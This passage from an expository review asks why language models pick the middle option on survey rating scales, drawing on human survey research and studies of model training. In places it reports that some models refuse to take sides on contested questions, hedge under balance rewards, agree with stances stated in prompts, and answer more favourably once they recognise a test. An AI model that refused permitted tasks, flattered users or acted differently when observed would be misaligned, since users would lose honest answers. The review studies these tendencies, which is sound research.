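| Midpoint choosers who picked "no opinion" in the follow-up | 65% | 66% | 53% |
| Midpoint choosers with no opinion, after coding of explanations | 79% | 84% | 69% |
| Midpoint choosers with an opinion in the middle, after coding | 18% | 13% | 26% |

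So between about two-thirds and five-sixths of the midpoint answers were hidden don't-knows. Taken at face value, answers to the first question would suggest that 30% of the public was neutral on the European Commission, when only about 5% had a view in the middle.

The hidden don't-knows also affected comparisons between groups. When Sturgis, Roberts and Smith treated all the midpoint answers as neutral, men appeared significantly more satisfied with the European Commission than women. When they removed the hidden don't-knows, the estimated gap fell by more than a third and was no longer statistically significant. The loss of significance was partly due to the smaller sample, 479 people instead of 735.

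To test whether these people chose the midpoint only because the card had no better option, the researchers repeated two of the questions with 2,084 new respondents in October 2008 and put "don't know" on the card for a random half. On the European Commission question, adding the option raised the share of "don't know" answers from 24% to 31%, but the share at the midpoint only fell from 25% to 24%. On the modified foods question, the midpoint share fell from 28% to 25%, which was also too small a change to count as an effect. Most people at the midpoint still turned out to have no opinion, so even with "don't know" on the card, they had chosen an answer that sounded more like a view.

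### Saved effort or saved face

Satisficing theory predicts that people with little interest in a subject are most likely to take a shortcut. Sturgis, Roberts and Smith predicted the opposite for hidden don't-knows. People who consider themselves interested in politics or science feel they ought to have opinions, so they should be more reluctant to admit having none. Among people without an opinion, the researchers therefore compared those who had said so at once with those who had first chosen the midpoint.

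On the European Commission question, 46% of the people with hidden don't-knows called themselves fairly or very interested in politics, compared with 30% of those who said "don't know" immediately. On modified foods, 36% of the first group and 24% of the second said they were interested in science. The gap on nanotechnology was smaller, 38% against 32%, and not statistically significant. Interest was therefore associated with choosing the midpoint, which supports the view that people were saving face and is harder to explain if they were saving effort. It's also unclear what effort the midpoint would save these people, since they have no opinion to retrieve and "don't know" is at least as easy to say.

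One weakness of this case is that the researchers inferred embarrassment from interest instead of measuring it, and interested people may simply try harder to use the scale the interviewer shows them. The second experiment makes this less likely, because its scale included "don't know". It is also odd that people too embarrassed to admit ignorance admitted it to the same interviewer a moment later. Perhaps the follow-up made the admission easier by listing it first among the answers. But a tired respondent might also have chosen it because it came first, in which case some of the hidden don't-knows would result from satisficing.

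The percentages don't generalize to other questions either. Sturgis, Roberts and Smith deliberately chose subjects that few people think about, and they describe their items as limiting cases. Questions about abortion or taxes would probably produce far fewer hidden don't-knows. Still, the study shows that a midpoint answer can come from someone who is neither neutral nor lazy, and that split-ballot experiments and questions about leanings would both fail to identify such answers.

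### What a shortcut would be in a language model

A language model doesn't get bored, and if each question starts a fresh conversation, the 300th is no different from the first. But two features of how models answer questionnaires could produce something like satisficing.

One is a limit on computation. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and in the usual design it does about the same amount of computation for each. When it can write out its reasoning, it can use hundreds or thousands of tokens on a hard question. If the prompt says "Only answer with the label", it has only one. The model can do some of the work while it processes the statement, so the label isn't a blind guess, but it can't list considerations for and against and then weigh them in writing.

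The other is the presence of a safe option. A model that has not reached a clear judgment must still produce a label, and the midpoint of a five-point scale is never more than two points from the right answer. Habitually giving the midpoint in such cases would replace retrieval and judgment, much as it does for a strong satisficer.

The difficulty with this second idea is that training before post-training gives an uncertain model no general reason to prefer the middle label. At that stage the model learns by predicting the next token, and the penalty for a wrong prediction depends only on the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. If the right label is 5, putting all the probability on 3 is as bad as putting it all on 1. An uncertain model should therefore spread its probability over several labels according to how common they are. Where most people agree with a statement,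 for example, the most likely label would be 4. A preference for 3 as the safe answer would have to come from somewhere else, most plausibly from post-training, in which people or other models judge whole answers and may well prefer a cautious one. In that case the model would have learned the shortcut from post-training, and the satisficing explanation would partly overlap with the training explanation.

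Krosnick's three causes still suggest predictions that researchers can check.

| Cause in people | Closest counterpart in models | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty of the question | Statements that need more knowledge or more steps of reasoning | More midpoints on harder statements |
| Low ability | Smaller or older models | More midpoints in weaker models |
| Low motivation | Little or no reasoning before the answer | Fewer midpoints with more reasoning |

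The last counterpart is only approximate, because a person with low motivation could think harder but doesn't, whereas a model with its reasoning turned off doesn't have the opportunity.

### Weaker models do not choose the middle more

Contrary to the satisficing prediction about ability, larger models in Rupprecht and colleagues' study moved toward a new midpoint somewhat more consistently than smaller ones.

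Data from personas suggest the same. In the Lithuanian workplace survey, the models released later in 2026 were more capable than their predecessors but did not appear to choose the midpoint less often. The Claude models also exceeded the employees' midpoint rate by much more than the Gemini models did, although both families include very capable models. Differences in training between the companies more plausibly explain this pattern than differences in ability.

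A defender of the theory could reply that weak models satisfice in other ways. Krosnick's account allows for many shortcuts, including agreeing with everything and choosing an option because of its place in the list. Llama 3.1 8B's strong preference for the last option could be one of them, and so could a few models' tendency to give the same number for every item of a personality inventory.

This reply undermines the reason for invoking the theory. If weak models take other shortcuts and stronger ones take the midpoint, the theory no longer predicts which models will choose the middle. The models' preference for the last option also matches human behaviour poorly. *Response Order Effects in Dichotomous Categorical Questions* explains that people show this preference mainly when an interviewer reads the list aloud, because the last option is then the freshest in memory. Models are given a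 written list, and people who read one tend to prefer the first option.

### An early comparison with human biases

*Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues, 2023), a study from the period of Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, tested the resemblance to people more broadly. It took questions from Pew Research Center surveys and produced 2,578 pairs, each with an original and an altered version. The alterations known to change people's answers included leading wording, replacing "not allow" with "forbid", reversing the options, adding "don't know" to a scale with a midpoint, and adding or removing the midpoint itself. Others, such as typos, normally have no effect on people. Nine models answered each version 50 times.

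No model showed the human pattern for all five biases, and every model changed its answers significantly in response to at least some of the typos and scrambled letters. The largest Llama 2 model without chat training came closest to people, but typos and scrambled letters still affected its answers on questions for three of the five biases. Model size had no consistent effect. These models are now very old, so we can infer little from the results about how current ones would behave. But the results do show that a model can match the human pattern on one bias and not on another, so a preference for the midpoint on its own is weak evidence that a human-like process produced it.

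People who are sure of their opinions are harder to sway with changes in wording. Tjuatja and colleagues measured a model's certainty by how concentrated its 50 answers were. In seven of the nine models, they found no relation between certainty and how much the answers changed with the wording, and in the other two they found a weak one. If models satisficed by taking shortcuts whenever they lacked a clear judgment, the relation should have been more common.

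They also let the models explain their reasoning before answering and found that their behaviour changed very little. These models were not trained to reason at length, so this test is weaker than a similar one would be today.

When a survey drops its middle option, people usually move to the mild options on either side. Models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, a form of post-training in which people's ratings of answers shape the model, were generally less affected by survey changes than the Llama 2 models without it. But when the middle option was removed, all but one of them showed a larger human-like shift than those Llama 2 models. A likely reason is that they had been choosing the middle more often to begin with, though Tjuatja and colleagues don't say so. If that is right, middle answers were associated with the training rather than with a lack of ability.

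The study also shows how hard it is to define "human-like". Tjuatja and colleagues assumed, following Schuman and Presser, that people without a view will move from the midpoint to "don't know" when both are available, but the British respondents in 2008 did not. A model that kept choosing the midpoint after "don't know" was added would have failed the test even though it behaved like those respondents.

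### Harder questions and more reasoning

The prediction about difficulty is largely untested, because difficulty is easy to confuse with controversy. For example, Gemini 1.5 Pro often gave no answer to questions about elections unless the options included a midpoint. Difficulty is an unlikely reason, since the questions are simple to understand and are covered extensively in training data, but the model's developer may not want it to take sides.

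Researchers could separate the explanations by comparing models' answers to obscure statements and divisive ones. If models choose the middle to avoid work, they should choose it more often on the priority that Britain should give to nanotechnology, which is obscure but not very divisive, than on abortion, which is familiar and extremely divisive. If they choose it because post-training taught them to stay out of disputes, the opposite should hold. Researchers would need many statements of each kind, plus easy uncontroversial ones for comparison, and would have to measure difficulty independently, for example by how much a model's answers vary between paraphrases.

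Researchers can measure shortcuts more directly with personas. Suppose a profile says that a woman has left three jobs because management kept reorganizing them, and the model must answer for her whether she likes change. A midpoint answer would fail to use the information in the prompt. If such failures became more common when the relevant sentence was in a longer profile, or when the model had to combine two facts, that would be good evidence of incomplete retrieval. The profiles in the Lithuanian survey contained too little about each employee's views for this test.

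In the most recent experiment on reasoning, six models repeated that survey with high reasoning effort. If lack of effort were the main cause of the compression, most of the models should have become more similar to the employees, but only half did. The experiment was only a partial test of satisficing.

### Whether models satisfice

People satisfice when they choose to settle for a worse answer because a better one would take more effort. To show that a model does the same, a researcher would have to show that it gives a different and better answer when it does more work, and that something leads it to do less. Nobody has shown either for midpoint answers. The prediction about ability fails, the prediction about reasoning has little support, and the prediction about difficulty hasn't been properly tested. For now, "satisficing" describes a resemblance between models' answers and some people's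 answers without identifying a cause.

"Satisficing" would be a poor description of a single-label answer even if computation turned out to matter, because a model limited to one token has no option to do more work. If its answers improved with room to reason, the format would be at fault, and the researcher could correct it by allowing more tokens.

The satisficing explanation could be literally true of models that control how long they reason. Developers often train such models not to waste tokens, which could teach a model to stop early on questions that seem unimportant, as survey questions might. If so, its reasoning should be shorter before a midpoint answer than before other answers to the same question, and making it continue should move some of its answers away from the middle. Researchers can easily check both predictions if they can see how many tokens the model used.

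The British finding carries over to models better than the saved-effort explanation does. People who would rather not say "don't know" choose the midpoint because it looks like an answer and commits them to nothing. Most of the models that Rupprecht and colleagues tested gave fewer non-answers when a midpoint was available, just as people in surveys give fewer "don't know" answers. This could happen in a model without any embarrassment if post-training discourages both refusing to answer and taking sides, because "neither agree nor disagree" is the only option on the scale that avoids both.

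## The training explanation: neutrality taught after pretraining

Pretraining teaches a language model to predict text. The resulting base model continues whatever text it receives and has no particular tendency to avoid politics. According to the training explanation, post-training teaches the model to avoid taking sides in disputes, and this behavior carries over to questionnaires.

In the strongest version of this argument, developers reward balanced replies because they want their chatbots to treat contested questions evenly. A rating scale has no room for arguments on both sides, so a model trained this way then picks the closest available answer, which is the midpoint. There is good evidence that developers want balance and that post-training can produce it in written replies, but much less evidence that the habit carries over to rating scales.

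### What developers ask for

OpenAI publishes a document called the Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. The aim of the section "Assume an objective point of view", according to TechRadar's *OpenAI just updated its 187-page rulebook*, is "fairly representing significant viewpoints from reliable sources without imposing an editorial stance". OpenAI is also wary of building its own morality into its models. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, it explains that it doesn't train models to choose which instructions to obey based on the company's own view of what is good for society, because that would put it in the position of "adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

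Anthropic deals more directly with opinions in *Claude's Constitution* (2026), the document it uses to shape the character of its Claude models. Claude may discuss the arguments on contested political topics such as abortion, but by default Anthropic wants it to follow "norms of professional reticence" and not share its personal opinions. According to Anthropic's *Claude new constitution*, the company uses the constitution at various stages of training, and Claude uses it to write training data.

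Neither company tells its models to choose the midpoint of a rating scale, and Anthropic's rules arguably discourage it. Anthropic allows Claude to keep an opinion to itself, but condemns "epistemic cowardice", meaning deliberately vague or non-committal answers that avoid controversy. Suppose a Claude model leans toward one side on abortion and is asked to rate the statement "Abortion should be legal in most cases". It could honestly decline to answer, but "neither agree nor disagree" would misreport its view. A forcing prompt forbids declining, so a model trained to withhold its opinion may choose the midpoint instead.

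The rules also cover only some of the results, because they concern controversial subjects and what the model says on its own behalf. Rules about political opinions don't apply to the Lithuanian workplace survey, in which models playing employees overused the midpoint. If post-training caused those answers, it must have taught the models to be cautious more generally.

Models also don't follow their developers' rules perfectly. *SpecEval* (2025) audited 16 models against such rules. Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 84% on Anthropic's rules, and GPT-4.1 scored 79% on OpenAI's. OpenAI's models did comparatively well at presenting varied political opinions.

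### One model before and after post-training

*The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026) compared the base and post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that Meta released in 2024. Both versions completed 84 unfinished sentences, such as "Abortion access in America should be..." and "The Vietnam War was..." Some were about contested policies, others about history or science, and a few about topics with no obvious connection to politics, such as the best way to cook a steak.

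The base model took sides, though not always the same side. It wrote that abortion access should be "a right, not a privilege" and that Medicare for All would "be a disaster for the American people". The post-trained version called abortion access a complex and sensitive topic and summarized the arguments for and against it. It described Medicare for All as a proposed reform. Both versions gave similar practical advice about steak.

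Tam also measured the change inside the model. In earlier work, Tam had trained a probe on 190,491 tweets by members of Congress to tell Republicans' tweets from Democrats'. A probe is a simple classifier whose input is a model's internal state, the numbers the model computes while it processes text. Given one tweet from each party, Tam's probe would score the Republican one higher about 94% of the time. The probe defines a direction in the space of internal states, and a state's position along that direction is its partisan score, which is positive for Republican and negative for Democratic.

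| Partisan score across the 84 sentences | Base model | Post-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | −0.500 | −0.011 |
| Highest | 1.253 | 0.388 |
| Average | 0.101 | 0.169 |
| Standard deviation | 0.235 | 0.07 |

The standard deviation fell by about 70%, while the average moved slightly further from zero.

The average was positive even though the post-trained model's text did not lean to the right. Tam found that about two-thirds of the average was a constant from the congressional tweets used in the analysis. The largest other contribution came from a feature that responds to numbered lists, citations and formal language, which were more common in Republican tweets. So the partisan score partly measures style. Some of the narrowing may have occurred because the post-trained model prepares to write the same kind of structured reply to almost everything.

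Other evidence in the study is harder to attribute to style. Tam identified five internal features that respond to recognizable partisan talking points, such as attacks on President Biden. Some were active on a few of the 84 sentences in the base model, but none were active on any of them in the post-trained model. Tam concludes that post-training left the model's knowledge of partisanship intact but disconnected it from what the model writes.

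The comparison has several weaknesses. Tam trained the probe only on the post-trained version, and warns that the base model's scores may not have a partisan meaning. Those scores show only how widely the base model's internal states vary along a direction that matters in the post-trained version. The study covers one small, older model and doesn't isolate which part of post-training made the difference. Completing a sentence also differs from rating a statement, because the model can qualify what it writes. Tam suggests that the left-wing lean in other studies may come from formats that don't allow such qualifications.

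The base model also probably had no political opinions for post-training to suppress. It completed "The Heritage Foundation promotes..." in the voice of that conservative think tank, and it referred to the American Civil Liberties Union as "we" when continuing a sentence about it. A base model imitates whoever might have written the text so far. Post-training replaced these many voices with one cautious voice.

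### Refusals and even-handedness in commercial models

If post-training teaches models to stay out of disputes, finished models should often decline to take sides, and one model tested in *MILLSTONE* (Triedman and Shmatikov, 2025) did. The test used 107 disputed questions from the Encyclopaedia Britannica's ProCon website, ranging from gun control to whether golf is a sport. Each prompt offered two opposing positions and required the model to pick one. Five models answered every question 90 times, and four more answered the ten questions on which the first five disagreed most.

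Claude Opus 4 refused to pick a position in 83% of its answers on gun control, 77% on American socialism, 74% on reparations for slavery and 38% on legal abortion. It refused more than 30% of the time on 19 of the 107 questions. The other models' average refusal rate was 0.2%.

Triedman and Shmatikov suspect that Anthropic deliberately trained Opus 4 to behave this way. The subjects fit the reticence about hot-button issues that Anthropic later described in its constitution. But another Anthropic model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, was among those that hardly ever refused. Opus 4's refusals also depended on the wording of the request as well as the subject, since they disappeared when the prompt included arguments about the question, even equally many for each side.

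The 0.2% refusal rate counts against the training explanation, since it means most of these models readily took sides. In 39% of the combinations of model and question, the model chose the same side at least 95% of the time. The explanation could still be right, because the prompts offered no midpoint. A model might have learned to prefer a neutral answer when one is available and to pick a side when the user demands a choice. Refusal rates can't test this, because they cover only cases where the instructions ruled out a neutral answer.

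Newer models also write less neutrally than we would expect from models that habitually stay out of disputes. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) paired subjects from opposite sides of politics, such as socialism and capitalism, or Obama and Reagan, and asked models to argue for and against each one. Another model graded whether the rhetoric was equally fair to both subjects in a pair (sentiment consistency) and how fully each reply followed the prompt (helpfulness consistency).

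| Model | Sentiment consistency | Helpfulness consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 47% | 88% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41% | 73% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38% | 76% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 33% | 79% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 31% | 83% |
| Grok 4.3 | 25% | 72% |

These models scored low on sentiment and high on helpfulness, the opposite of what we would expect from a model that hedged on every political request. For example, GPT-5.5 wrote a long attack on Christianity when asked, but declined to make a "blanket attack" on Islam and criticized specific laws and movements instead. The grader was GPT-5.5 itself, and the percentages depend on how strict the grader is, but the ranking of the models stayed the same with other graders.

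Developers who reward a model for balance could easily teach it to avoid answering, unless they guard against this. Phan and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-14B, with a grader that placed each reply on a scale from 1 (left-leaning) to 5 (right-leaning) and gave the highest reward for a 3. They report that this reward alone pushes a model toward hedging, refusing and presenting both sides instead of answering. To prevent this, they multiplied the reward by a helpfulness score that was low for noncommittal replies, and added other training examples that rewarded only helpfulness. The model's sentiment consistency rose from 21% to 62% and its helpfulness from 52% to 95%.

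### Why people's approval might reward balance

A developer could teach neutrality unintentionally by rewarding replies that people like. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked 7,434 Americans to rate chatbot replies to questions about 20 divisive issues. Their paper, *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, defines a neutral reply by the approval it gets from people on each side. A reply qualifies only if no other reply would win more approval from one side without losing some from the other. Among the replies that qualify, the neutral one is the reply that the two sides approve of most equally.

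Suppose a model is asked about gun control. Supporters give its first reply an approval score of 0.8, and opponents give it 0.4. Both groups give a second reply 0.65 and a refusal 0.3. The second reply is the neutral one. The refusal also treats the sides equally, but it fails the first test because both sides prefer the second reply.

The replies that most often met this definition had a short paragraph for each side and a closing sentence that acknowledged reasonable disagreement. On average, the two sides' approval of these replies differed by less than 5%, and was less than 10% below their approval of replies that argued only for their own side. A developer who trained a model on ratings from a politically mixed group would therefore probably reward two-sided replies, even without a written rule. Developers also have political reasons to reward such replies. Stray and colleagues note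 that the White House began to require "ideologically neutral" AI from government contractors in July 2025, and that companies have tuned their models on their own neutrality tests.

Even so, the default replies of four of the five models in the study, all except Grok, pleased liberals more than conservatives on average. The participants also rated paragraphs rather than numbers. People might like a bare 3 on a rating scale no better than a refusal, because it presents neither side's arguments.

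### Approval that is not divided

People largely agree on the better answer to many personality and value statements. Few would object, for example, to a chatbot that claims to be conscientious. On such statements, socially desirable responding should push a model away from the middle. An early study, *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses* (Salecha, Ireland and colleagues, 2024), found such a push. In late 2023, the researchers gave a 100-item personality questionnaire to models including GPT-4 and varied how many items each prompt contained.

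| GPT-4's average score (1 to 5) | One item per prompt | 20 items per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.31 | 4.09 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.25 | 4.20 |
| Extraversion | 3.00 | 3.74 |
| Agreeableness | 3.64 | 4.41 |
| Neuroticism | 2.87 | 2.02 |

Every score moved in the direction people approve of, by an average of about 0.8 points, or 1.2 times the standard deviation among humans. This is probably because a batch of items reveals the questionnaire's purpose. Shown five items, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 identified them as part of a personality survey more than 90% of the time. Telling GPT-4 that the items came from a personality survey had about the same effect on its scores as showing it five items at once. When Salecha and colleagues reverse-keyed every item, the shift was about half as large, so acquiescence might explain part of it but probably not all.

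These models are now very old, but the result shows that a neutral score can depend on how many items are in each prompt. With one item per prompt, GPT-4 scored near the middle, like an average person, and a researcher who used only that format could have called it neutral. With 20 items per prompt, the same model looked unusually well adjusted.

The study doesn't show that post-training caused the shift, because it compared only finished models. In an interview with Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, Johannes Eichstaedt suggested that training on human feedback had contributed. Aadesh Salecha thought it was very hard to trace the bias to one phase of training.

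If post-training rewards whatever people approve of, its effect should differ from statement to statement. Almost everyone would approve of a chatbot that agrees it is important to help others, so training should push that answer toward the "agree" end of the scale. People disagree about whether the rich pay too much tax, so training should push that answer toward the middle. Researchers could test this by asking people with opposing views how much they would approve of each possible answer from a chatbot, and comparing these ratings with the models' answers. Nobody seems to have done this across the items of a questionnaire.

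Even a positive result would not establish the cause. A person with ordinary moral values and moderate politics would also give strong answers on kindness and middling ones on tax, and a model reporting its views accurately might do the same. To tell whether the model had been taught neutrality, researchers would have to check whether the pattern appears during post-training.

### Giving the same questions to successive checkpoints

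To test the training explanation cleanly, researchers would give the same statements to saved copies of a model, called checkpoints, from before and after each stage of post-training. The first stage is usually supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example replies. In the next stage, preference optimization, it learns from pairs of better and worse replies. Many developers then add reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's own attempts at tasks. The OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 models come with a public checkpoint for every stage. Researchers would need to include both contested and uncontested statements, use a scale with a midpoint, and present the answer options in both orders.

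The main difficulty is that base models don't reliably answer questions. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) deals with this by putting three worked examples in the prompt. On a rating scale, that could distort the result, since a model might copy the numbers in the examples. *The One-Word Census* (2026) instead reads the probability that the base model gives to each possible answer, which is safer.

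That study asked for single words, not ratings. Supervised fine-tuning caused most of the increase in similarity among the models' written answers. But the base models already ranked the most popular answer first in 56% to 68% of categories when choosing among finished models' top answers, compared with 17% by chance. A preference for the midpoint could likewise exist before post-training without appearing in what the base model writes, so whether a study detects it may depend on the method.

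The best evidence that post-training can cause neutrality comes from written replies. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) trained copies of the same base models on different data and repeatedly asked them 550 questions on 11 topics. GPT-4o classified each reply as supporting, opposing or neutral. When they trained one copy of a small Llama 3 model on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with GPT-3.5, its share of neutral replies about immigration rose by 38 percentage points, nearly all of it in the first tenth of training. In another copy, trained on a set of task instructions called Alpaca, the neutral share rose by only 1 point and the share supporting immigration rose by 15.

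Because the two copies started out identical, the training data must have caused the difference. Bhatia and colleagues think the first copy picked up its neutrality from GPT-3.5, which often gave neutral, refusal-like replies. If so, a model can learn neutrality from an older model even if its developer didn't ask for it.

Preference optimization, by contrast, lowered the share of neutral replies in every test of three methods on abortion, immigration and climate change, by 5 to 24 percentage points. These tests used a single set of preference data, and other data might well have raised the share. Still, the results are evidence that training on preferences doesn't always favour caution.

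Other experiments with checkpoints found effects that could move questionnaire answers in other directions. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) found that post-training made models in all four of the families it tested more likely to agree with a stance stated in the prompt. In OLMo 3.1 32B, this effect rose from 19 to 42 points during preference optimization. If a model treats a questionnaire statement as the user's opinion, the same training could make it agree with the statement more often.

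Balanced data can also produce a middle score. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on data that favoured two groups equally, and most of the model's agreement scores were close to 0.5. A model can get such a score, or an average of 3 on a rating scale, while taking a side in every answer.

Song and colleagues came closest to a clean test of this explanation by giving the 40-item Portrait Values Questionnaire to four base models and their post-trained versions. On average, the value an item measured explained 42% of the variation in a model's scores before post-training and 61% afterwards. Scores on prosocial scales rose in 11 of 12 comparisons. A model that had learned to rate everything near the middle would show neither change.

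The first change disappeared when Song and colleagues rewrote the items to make the values harder to recognize. The share explained was then 45% both before and after post-training. This fits the finding that GPT-4's personality scores shifted once it could identify what was being tested.

These results contradict the simplest version of the training explanation, in which post-training pulls all answers toward the middle. They leave open whether post-training does this for contested statements. Portraits of helpful people are hardly controversial, the portrait questionnaire has no midpoint, and Song and colleagues compared models only before and after all of post-training. None of these checkpoint studies counted midpoint answers to political statements at each stage.

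## The moderation explanation: neutral answers as undecided or moderate views

According to the moderation explanation, a model's neutral answers accurately reflect its position. This is plausible for many value questions, because they leave out the facts on which the answer depends. For example, a doctor might keep almost every diagnosis secret but warn a patient's partner about a dangerous infection if the patient refused to. Both decisions follow from one coherent view of medical confidentiality, but that view doesn't rank privacy and protecting people in general. If she were asked which should generally take priority, her most accurate answer would be "it depends", and the closest option on a rating scale is usually the midpoint.

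A model can also misjudge when "it depends" is the right answer. Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026) tested this in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, using questions that have a correct answer. They gave four models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, a person's ranking of single items and asked which of two bundles the person would prefer. If one bundle holds the person's favourite item and the other holds the second and third favourites, the ranking doesn't show which bundle the person would prefer. All four models nearly always picked the bundle with the favourite item, even when it held 1 item and the other held 20.

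Offering "there is not enough information to decide" as an answer improved results on some tasks. But on a task about incomplete rankings, it led Claude Sonnet 4.5 to choose that answer even when the information settled the question. A model that often answers "it depends" could therefore be identifying open questions correctly or overusing the option. Value questions have no answer key, so researchers need another way to tell the two apart.

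### Five kinds of neutral view

Several different views can lie behind a neutral answer, and they predict different behaviour when a researcher changes the question.

| Kind of view | What lies behind the neutral answer | What should change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Moderation | A definite position between the two sides | A proposal that goes too far in either direction |
| Ambivalence | Strong reasons on both sides | A large new reason for one side, but not a small one |
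| Indifference | Two options that are exactly as good as each other | Any improvement to one option, however small |
| Context-dependence | Different verdicts in different situations | Relevant details of the situation |
| No view | Nothing that favours any answer | Wording, order and labels |

Indifference and ambivalence are easy to confuse. A person who is indifferent between two job offers will take either one as soon as it pays $100 more. A person torn between becoming a lawyer and becoming a musician will still be torn if the law firm adds $100, so she was not indifferent. Philosophers call this the small-improvement argument for the view that two options can be hard to compare without being equally good.

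A model with a context-dependent view and a model with no view will both give different answers to different prompts, but they respond to different changes in the prompt. The doctor's answer changes when the infection becomes more dangerous, but not when "privacy" and "protection" swap places in the question. If a model's answers changed with the order of the options but not with the danger, its neutral average would be more like the hidden don't-knows in human surveys.

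Moderation is the only one of the five explanations in which the respondent holds a middle position on the question itself. Someone who answers "it depends", for example, may hold quite radical views about each case.

### What would count as a moderate view in a model

Researchers can look for such views without deciding whether language models have experiences or convictions, because a view can be understood as a disposition, a tendency to respond in a certain way under certain conditions. On this definition, a model has a moderate view of the top tax rate if it favours middling rates when it has to choose between specific tax proposals, and takes about the same position when the researcher rewords the statement, reverses the answers or asks for a written reply.

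Consistency alone doesn't show that a model holds moderate views. A model that returns 3 for every item in a personality inventory is consistent, but it would also return 3 for the statement that the top tax rate should be 95%. A moderate would reject both that statement and the statement that the top rate should be zero.

The requirement about specific choices leaves open which behaviour should count. In *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), models choose between two tasks and must then do the one they chose, so the answer has a consequence. A stricter standard is that a preference should motivate the model. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this on seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2. They had each model choose between many pairs of outcomes, such as lives saved in different countries, and worked out a ranking that predicted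 94% of the model's other choices. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition. If the piece won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low.

The ranking made no difference to the quality of the work. Judges who could not see the outcome preferred the piece written for the high-ranked outcome 51% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. When the prompt instead urged the model to do its best, the judges preferred the result 77% of the time, so the models were able to write better. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent choices are not evidence that a preference affects behaviour in other contexts. The finding may depend on the task, since *Value Leakage* (2026) reports that models' persistence in a task leading to a donation varied with who would receive the money.

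Motivation is probably too strict a test of whether a model has the views a questionnaire is meant to measure. A good civil servant writes equally careful briefs for policies she supports and opposes, but she still has political views, which would show in how she votes. The closest equivalent for a model is what it chooses or recommends when the question comes up in a specific case.

### Coherent preferences from forced choices

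The best-known challenge to the moderation explanation is *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025), which found that models have preferences about almost everything. If that is right, a model that rates two values as equally important may still have a preference that its rating doesn't show. The researchers wrote 500 descriptions of possible outcomes, ranging from "You receive a pet parrot" to AIs gaining the right to own property. They showed 23 models pairs of these outcomes, asked which state of the world the model would prefer, and accepted only "A" or "B" as an answer. They generally asked each question ten times and presented the outcomes in both orders.

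Mazeika and colleagues then fitted a Thurstonian model, a statistical method that psychologists have long used for comparisons. It represents the value of each outcome to the chooser as a bell curve with a mean μ and a variance σ². The probability that the chooser prefers x to y is

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ is a standard function that turns the result into a probability. If the two means are equal, the probability is 50%. If they are 1 apart and each variance is 0.5, it is about 84%. The better one set of curves predicts all of a model's choices, the more coherent its preferences are.

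Larger models had more coherent preferences by this measure. They also chose more decisively and rarely had cyclic preferences, such as preferring x to y, y to z and z to x. In the largest models, the probability of such a cycle was below 1%. These models are now old, but Zhou and Ackerman applied the same method to newer models and got similar results.

The theory behind the method allows an agent to be indifferent between two outcomes, or to have a preferential gap, where it has no settled comparison between them. But a model that can only answer "A" or "B" cannot report either. On close pairs, some models chose by position. GPT-4o often picked A whichever outcome was listed there, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet picked B. Averaged over both orders, such answers give each outcome 50%, which Mazeika and colleagues interpret as indifference.

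GPT-4o's choice between a car and money illustrates this. Offered a car or $3,000, the model picked whichever option was labeled A. At $10,000 it always took the money, and at $1,000 it always took the car. So the model's answers depended on the options, except when the two were close in value. Across many models, averaging over both orders also made the fitted curves better at predicting held-out choices.

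An economic experiment supports the link between position and closeness. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) asked seven open-weight models to choose between two investment portfolios and showed each pair in both orders. They counted how often a model picked the same position both times.

| Portfolios on offer | Choices decided by position |
|---|---|
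| One has a higher return and a lower risk | 0% |
| One has a higher return but also a higher risk | 14% |
| Both are equally good by the model's own estimated preferences | 42% |

Always picking A, even when the two options are swapped, is a fairly good sign that a model has little preference between them. Mazeika and colleagues call this a learned strategy for expressing indifference, but their evidence doesn't establish that. A slight bias toward the first option would have the same effect without any strategy, because it would decide the answer only when the model had no strong preference.

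It is also unclear whether the model is strictly indifferent. Mazeika and colleagues describe GPT-4o as lacking a strong opinion on "intermediate trade-offs", which suggests that it picks option A across a range of sums. Suppose it did so for both $3,000 and $3,500. It can't be indifferent between the car and both sums, because it would surely prefer $3,500 to $3,000. By the small-improvement argument, it has a preferential gap, which shows up as a tie after averaging.

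Forced comparisons also hide context-dependence. If a model would favour privacy in some situations and protection in others, the comparison can record only a preference for one or an even split. The method ranks every outcome whether or not the model has a settled view of it, so a coherent ranking doesn't show that the model's neutral answers are false.

A model can also produce some of these rankings and still choose an explicitly neutral answer when one is offered. One of the most alarming results in *Utility Engineering* was that GPT-4o seemed to value lives differently depending on the country. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) compared the same countries on a scale that included "no preference", and GPT-4o chose that answer for every pair. When the scale didn't include that option, the unequal values returned. Anyone who thinks lives count equally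 would answer "no preference" here, and that answer would express a firm moral position.

### Letting models decline to choose

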